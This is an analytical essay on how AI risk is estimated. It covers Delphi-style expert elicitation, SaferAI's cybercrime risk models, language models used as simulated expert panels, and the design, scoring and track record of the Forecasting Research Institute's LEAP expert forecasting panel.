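The pilot used a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which experts read the same briefing and separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, including the reasons for unusual answers, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers converge, which typically takes three to four months. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to abandon an earlier answer. The IDEA protocol, which SaferAI followed, adds open discussion and doesn't aim for consensus.

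Experts' answers can converge without their combined estimate becoming more accurate. Suppose five experts answer 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and each then moves halfway to the average, giving 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. The spread has halved, but the average is still 40%, so the combined estimate is as accurate as before. Someone who saw only the second round could take the narrower spread as a sign that the panel knew more than it did.

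Experts may also change their estimates because they have learned something. In Group B, one expert answered 75% for the easiest task, then dropped to 30% after seeing that the other two had said about 25%. The first answer probably came from a misunderstanding, which is the kind of mistake discussion should correct.

The fourth task is more worrying. Group A's answers went from 40%, 55% and 60% to 55%, 60% and 60%, and Group B's went from 32% and 35% to 33% and 33%. The answers within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25, so the groups can't both have been converging on the truth.

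The researchers didn't assign people to groups at random, so part of the gap may reflect who was in each group. But discussion clearly had some influence. On the last task, a member of Group B wrote that the discussions had persuaded them to think less about whether a puzzle was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. So from the second task on, even the "first" estimates were not fully independent. Organisers with enough experts could randomly divide them into several groups and report the differences between groups, to show how much a result depends on who talked to whom.

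### Multiplying along a chain

An attack usually needs several steps to succeed. If there are five, and each has a 50% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of completing the attack is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3.1%

If each of the five steps has a 60% chance of success, the whole attack has a 7.8% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the whole attack has a 3.1% chance. Few experts could say with confidence which figure is right for a step, yet the choice changes the overall estimate by a factor of 2.5. If the pilot's two groups had disagreed about all five steps as much as they did about the hardest task, Group A's estimate for the whole attack would have been 19% and Group B's 0.8%.

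Errors multiply like this only if they go in the same direction. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 and the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. But the pilot's groups disagreed about whether people can learn anything about real attacks from contest puzzles, and that disagreement would affect their answers for nearly every step.

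The condition "given that the earlier ones succeeded" also affects the estimate, because criminals who have completed four difficult steps are probably skilled, so their chance at the fifth is better than average. In the extreme case, half of all groups can do every step and the other half can do none. The average success rate for each step is then 50%, and the chance of completing the whole attack is also 50%. An expert who forgot the condition would multiply 50% by itself across the five steps and get 3.1%.

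Leaving out alternative routes also makes the risk look too small. If attackers could try ten independent routes, each with a 3.1% chance of success, at least one would work 27% of the time.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components were independent, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. With 95% confidence in each, the developer could be only 70% confident in the conclusion.

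### SaferAI's nine risk models

In December 2025, SaferAI published models of nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected annual loss from each type by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack. If AI raised all four factors by 20%, the expected loss would roughly double.

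Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small company. SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine took part. The procedure was much more careful than in the pilot:

- The experts gave ranges, using the four-step question, instead of single probabilities.
- They worked in their own time over weeks, with an online discussion between the two rounds, and superforecasters questioned their reasoning.
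- They practised on calibration exercises, according to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).
- The researchers defined "can solve" as solving a task more than nine times out of ten.

Each expert had a lot of work to do, with 50 best guesses per round (ten factors at five levels of AI ability), all with ranges and reasons. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of ability on one factor, and another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing. The experts still saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimates with each level, as in the pilot.

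SaferAI's way of combining the experts' answers deals with one problem of multiplying them. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. An expert's pessimism about every factor therefore carries through to the product. If the computer drew each factor from a different expert, high and low answers would partly cancel, and the result would look too certain.

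The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't measure calibration, since the whole group could be far from the truth.

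### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight models, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five different security specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Barrett and colleagues tried a larger simulated panel earlier in 2025. They assigned job titles such as "Economist" to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini and ran up to five Delphi rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten points. They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that opened after the model's training data ended and had since resolved. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, although those forecasts reflected months of later news.

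However, the simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus, and forecasts that stay near the overall frequency of the events can be well calibrated without being informative. With only 100 questions, the difference in calibration could also be partly luck.

Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to estimate the probabilities of eight doubts about a safety case, such as whether developers would be reluctant to shut down a profitable system. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. Success on resolved questions is weak support for these figures, because the doubts have no resolution criteria and so nobody could check the forecasts afterwards. The figures varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points when the researchers repeated the procedure, but consistent estimates can still be biased. The method also gives more weight to simulated experts who change their answers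 least between rounds, whether or not those answers are accurate.

SaferAI could compare its simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. After the estimates were multiplied together, the human estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

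The stand-ins also produced some odd results. In the models of espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies, giving criminals the best AI then available *reduced* the expected loss. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that these experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average by itself. SaferAI's formula for the average of a quantity is

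(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline for some quantity is 0 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, the average is 23. If a simulated expert estimates that AI would raise the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of 5 to 19, the average falls to 12. In the model, AI then roughly halves the quantity, even though the expert raised its most likely value.

Lorenz and Fritz tested newer simulated panels more thoroughly. (Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's report on the nine models.) They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average. But their ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a benchmark score is also much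 easier than judging what the score means for crime.

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. A model's agreement with experts is hard to interpret when it depends so much on which experts it is compared with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, also concludes that even the human baseline is uncertain.

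In their repeat of the ransomware study, the invented job titles added little variety. In the first round, estimates differed by 2.4 points between roles played by the same model and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After feedback, each model's panel had nearly converged, with a gap of 0.5 points between roles, but the gap between models was still 4.4 points.

Simulated panels are more useful for finding faults in the questions. In the ransomware study, both panels gave strangely low figures for the ransom. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that these victims pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two figures, although the question was only about the amount paid by victims who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Rerunning a human panel to fix one ambiguous sentence would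 have taken weeks, so it makes sense to test questions on a language model before experts see them.

### Are the numbers worth having?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that numbers make a risk assessment easier to prove wrong. The claim that AI will "significantly" increase damage is compatible with almost any outcome, but a forecast of a tenfold increase is hard to defend if losses barely change. Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. Both groups in the pilot could have agreed that advanced AI would help criminals without noticing that one meant an increase of 13 percentage points and the other 47.

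The usual objection is false precision. One expert in the pilot gave a first estimate of 25.1%, 0.1 percentage points above the baseline, which presumably meant "hardly any effect". Multiplying many such answers together produces an annual loss in dollars that looks as exact as an accounting figure. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around.

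SaferAI partly agrees. It advises against basing decisions on its exact figures and suggests using them to compare risks and set priorities. Even these uses seem too ambitious for the eight models that rely on simulated experts, because the shape of a range can determine whether AI appears to raise or lower a risk. A regulator who set a limit on expected losses would be relying on a figure that can change tenfold depending on whether people or a language model made the estimates. The models are better suited to showing which assumption matters most, so that researchers know what to measure next.

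Researchers could eventually test some of the estimates against measurements. SaferAI hopes to record predictions before trials in which people attempt security tasks with and without AI. It also suggests checking the models against data from companies that track attacks. One of its ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI can solve every task on a second benchmark, BountyBench. But AI and crime are both changing quickly, so even if attacks rose, it would be hard to show that AI had caused the increase.

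## A standing panel of AI experts: LEAP

FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow how experts' views change and find out which experts forecast well. SaferAI's human panels don't allow this because each was assembled for a single project. In LEAP, the same people answer a new survey, called a wave, about once a month. FRI plans to continue for at least three years, repeat some of the questions and score the forecasts as the answers become known.

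### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three waves. A total of 339 experts completed at least one wave: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. For comparison, FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

FRI looked for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of leading AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. AI Impacts instead writes to researchers who publish at leading venues. FRI listed about 4,000 people, and fewer than one in ten took part.

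The people who joined the panel differed from those FRI first set out to recruit. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited, and 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18%. FRI defined ties to effective altruism broadly, counting anyone who worked on AI safety. To correct for these differences, FRI gives some respondents more weight than others. If it adjusted only for effective altruism, each respondent with such ties would count as half a person (14/28) and each of the others as about 1.2 people (86/72). FRI adjusts for several traits at once, including age, experience and continent.

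The weights barely changed the results, which is reassuring, but they can correct only for traits that FRI measured. FRI also has to assume that laboratory staff who joined the panel think like those who declined, and it can't check this.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and FRI adds prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Each wave has five or six questions, so the median expert spent about eight minutes per question, compared with about one minute in AI Impacts' survey. The experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. The number of experts completing a wave fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, but by only another 4% in the third.

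### Uncertainty within and between experts

LEAP's experts give point estimates, quantile forecasts and probabilities of events. For quantities such as a benchmark score, they usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles.

Quantiles let FRI separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. It fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves as in a linear pool, and splits the variance of the result:

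total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts' means

Suppose one expert expects a technology to arrive around 2035 and another around 2065, each with a standard deviation of five years. The variance within experts is 25 and the variance between them is 225, so disagreement accounts for 90% of the total. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variance was within experts and 51% was between them. Even if the experts agreed on the most likely outcomes, about half the variance would remain.

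The split depends on the shape of the fitted curves, especially beyond the 25% and 75% values. If experts' ranges are too narrow, as they usually are in other studies, the true share within experts should be larger.

### Everyone sees the baseline

Before answering, panelists read the resolution criteria and some background, usually with a historical baseline. This works like an informational treatment, but FRI can't measure its effect because every panelist gets the information and none give estimates beforehand.

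The baseline could strongly influence the forecasts. The median expert expected private investment in AI to reach $260 billion in 2030, twice the 2024 baseline of $130 billion. Doubling a known figure may be a sensible way to forecast, or the experts may have started from it and adjusted too little.

One baseline turned out to be doubtful. When FRI asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist, it showed panelists a figure of 2% from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues adopted the midpoint, 4.1%, but the panel had already answered. The experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*.

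The forecast for 2025 was therefore twice the baseline that the experts saw, but no higher than the revised figure for the year before. It's hard to know what they would have said if they had seen 4.1%, because it depends on how they used the number:

| | Forecast given after seeing 2% | If experts multiply the baseline | If experts add to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| 2030 | 18% | 37% | 20% |

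Murphy and colleagues describe the 2030 forecast as a more than fourfold rise, which is correct if the rise is measured from 4.1%, but someone who saw 2% and answered 18% was forecasting a ninefold rise.

The outcome for 2025 was 5.7%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, is a member of the panel. By that figure, the experts underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Yet they had predicted that use would double, and the rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is only 39%, so much of their error could have come from the baseline. The comparison is rough, because 5.7% is also within the revised range for 2024.

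FRI could have tested how strongly a baseline influences experts by telling a random half of the panel about the revised figure, asking everyone to forecast again, and comparing the two halves' forecasts.

### Predicting what the panel will say

Nobody can look up whether AI progress between 2025 and 2030 was "rapid", so FRI scores forecasts on such questions against the panel's own judgment. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one at that time as the best match for reality. On average, the experts estimated 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

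Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a share of votes isn't a probability. Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, illustrates the difference with an election forecast, in which a model that predicts 55% of the vote for a candidate may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

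Suppose an expert really does think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, since some people will misjudge or read the description generously. Her best answer depends on how FRI scores it. Under squared error, she should give the average of the two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities:

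0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Under absolute error, she should give the median, which is 20% because that is the more likely of the two shares. Her expected error would then be 16 percentage points, compared with about 25 if she answered 36%. FRI used squared error, so the expert who believes 23% should have answered 36%.

The calculation also works backwards, from an expert's answer to her probability of rapid progress. If an expert with the same view of the panel answered 23%, her probability would be (23 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 4%. If she expected 60% of panelists to choose "rapid" when it was true and 5% when it wasn't, the same answer would imply about 33%. Her answer equals her probability only if she expects the whole panel to agree and be right, and if FRI scores answers by squared error.

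Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. One, commenting on Yarrow's post, admitted misreading the question as asking how likely each scenario was to get the most votes. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report would have described their answers correctly by accident. Nobody can now tell which question each person answered.

A LEAP report co-author replied to Yarrow that letting the panel decide allows the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to reward accuracy, and at first defended presenting the results as probabilities. After further criticism, FRI changed the wording in early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". FRI made the same correction to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

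The mistake affected one question out of 18, but it was an important one because Murphy and colleagues had used the 23% as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. They had other evidence for this, including a forecast that white-collar employment would still grow.

A simple fix is to ask for each panelist's own probability as well, even though FRI can't score it. Another is to ask about a majority, as FRI did in wave 8 when it asked for the chance that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A majority either agrees or doesn't, so the answer is a probability, although it still includes the chance that the panel is wrong. This approach also requires the panel to still exist, and FRI has committed to three years of surveys, which end before even the question about 2030 can be resolved.

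Written criteria avoid these problems but can exclude events that a question was meant to capture. In wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. A reader who wants to know when governments will start restricting powerful AI might reasonably count it.

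### Three scenarios and no fourth

Yarrow originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one describes a lot of progress. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent, and write respectable short stories. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists could not choose a world in which AI hardly improves, so the options may have encouraged them to treat fast progress as normal.

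The report's author replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone expecting less than the slow scenario could still choose it. FRI had tried a version that also described current capabilities, but was concerned about making the survey longer. Other LEAP questions allow for much smaller changes. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI could already do what the slow scenario described.

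These are good reasons to think that panelists could express a low forecast, but they don't show that the list had no influence. An available option can still look extreme if it is the slowest on the list. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, argued that respondents can't have found the slow scenario very demanding, since they expected only 28% of panelists to choose it. Yarrow answered that a figure of 95% could also have been used to argue that the question was unbiased, on the grounds that respondents had seen through the framing. The 28% figure is not evidence that the question was unbiased if any other figure could have supported the same conclusion.

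FRI says it is including tests of framing in LEAP. For this question, it could show a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress. If the list of scenarios doesn't affect the answers, the share for rapid progress should be about the same in both halves, and the new scenario should take its share mainly from slow progress.

### The same people nine months later

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. If the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares only those who answered both times, a change in the forecasts can't come from a change in who answered. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* makes this comparison for 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in wave 1, in the summer of 2025, and in wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

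The question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040, and FRI used these to calculate the average level each panelist expected.

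| | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts, and the gap between the two groups halved. Nine months of AI news may have changed more minds than the months of organised argument in FRI's persuasion tournament, which changed few. However, this question was about impact rather than extinction, and the two groups started much closer together than in the tournament.

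The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than that. Some of those changes must be noise, since few people will have remembered what they wrote the previous summer. FRI had also published the first results between the two rounds, so superforecasters may have moved towards the experts after seeing their answers. The panel had no control group, so the effect of seeing those results can't be separated from the effect of the news.

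In Wave 8, the panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

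The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving. For someone who gave exactly these answers, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it would reach 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. AI Impacts' date of 2042 is unconditional and refers to a different milestone.

### A new result in the middle of a survey

In wave 8, FRI asked about METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the forecasts for the end of the year.

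This was an accidental information treatment, because people who answered before 8 May knew only the old record, while some who answered later had seen the new one. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions the new figure but does not report comparing forecasts from before and after that date.

The comparison would be worth making, but it would be weak evidence because few people may have answered in the last days, and people who leave a survey until the deadline may differ from those who start early. FRI could check for such a difference by seeing whether late respondents also answered unrelated questions differently. It could also count late forecasts below 3.1 hours. These were already wrong, since the question asked for the longest horizon achieved by the end of the year, and anyone who gave one presumably hadn't seen the news.

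The experts' answers to two of the questions are also hard to reconcile. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. But when FRI asked when AI would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they didn't connect the two questions. As in AI Impacts' surveys, the answers seem to depend on whether researchers ask for the value at a given date or the date for a given value.

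### Forecasts for a slow world and a rapid one

We can't tell from an ordinary employment forecast how the forecaster thinks AI will affect jobs. In the first waves, the median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Murphy and colleagues point out that they didn't ask how much of the change AI would cause. Some experts may have had a recession or an ageing population in mind.

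FRI therefore began asking for conditional forecasts based on its progress scenarios. For a companion study of AI's economic effects in 2026, researchers questioned economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public. They asked how quickly AI would advance, and what that progress would do to economic growth, productivity, labour-force participation and inequality. LEAP's waves 9 and 10, in May to July 2026, took the same approach to catastrophes, crime and health. These are the experts' median forecasts, from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*:

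| Outcome | If progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years), by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

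The median expert also expected that, if progress is rapid, advanced economies would grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. For developing economies, the forecast was close to 6%, about the rate they averaged in the 2000s. Experts expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in every scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) concludes that moving from slow to rapid AI progress would raise the risk of catastrophe about fivefold. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. These forecasts are conditional, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stresses that readers usually want to know about cause and effect. As with FRI's forecasts about biological safeguards, some of the difference may come from whatever tends to accompany rapid progress, such as weak regulation, so slowing AI down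 might reduce the risk by less than the table suggests.

The forecasts in the slow column are also for a world in which AI progresses. If Yarrow is right about how demanding the slow scenario is, the risk would be even lower in a world where AI stalled.

The catastrophe forecasts do offer an indirect check on the disputed scenario question. Without any assumption about the speed of progress, experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Someone who gave all of these answers must think the chance of rapid progress is at most about a quarter:

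(0.3 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 24% and (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 25%

The chance would be lower if moderate progress is riskier than slow progress. This is weak evidence, because group medians don't have to be consistent with each other the way one person's beliefs should be. But it suggests that the panel's real probability of rapid progress was not far above the 23% that FRI first reported, and may have been below it.

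FRI has also built a dashboard where language models forecast catastrophic risks continuously rather than in monthly surveys. Astral Codex Ten, writing after conversations with FRI staff, reports that when FRI tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is still unclear how far the models have caught up, so a human panel may remain most useful for conditional questions.

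### The panel's record so far

LEAP's early forecasts of AI capabilities were mostly too low, as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) 2022 tournament had been. In wave 4 (late 2025), the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

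A reader commenting on that post noted that the score was based on only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck has a large effect on scores in such a small test. A model that typically solves 14% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. But the question was about the best score by any model, and the best of five such models would do that about 22% of the time if their results were independent. Experts who considered only a typical model's ability would have forecast too low. Luck is less likely to explain the 53% that Todd reports AI had reached by the end of 2025.

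Todd compared several other LEAP forecasts with events up to October 2026:

| Question | Forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by 2030 (median expert) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, not yet formally validated |
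| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. He thinks the heads of AI companies, whom Murphy and colleagues had contrasted with the more cautious panel, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress himself, forecasting a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. He thinks one of his mistakes was to expect scores to rise by a steady number of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% should have suggested one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

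Checking forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast of 75% by 2030 is already too low if AI reaches 94% in 2026, but if AI is still at 30% then, nobody can call the forecast wrong until 2030. Todd's list therefore probably exaggerates how often the panel was too low, though not how far off it was on FrontierMath. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

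To judge the panel, readers need the full reports as well as the summaries. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that FRI's post about wave 5 left out nuance from the full report on when AI would beat superforecasters.

FRI hopes to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about the long run. On the questions that have moved so far, anyone who expected fast progress in AI would rank near the top, whether through good judgment or general optimism. Questions about employment, economic growth and the adoption of AI at work would help to distinguish good judgment from optimism, because an optimist could easily forecast too much on them. The ranges that panelists gave would also help. About half of the outcomes should fall between a calibrated panelist's 25% and 75% values, and a panelist whose ranges are all too high from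 optimism, or all too low from scepticism, will miss that target.
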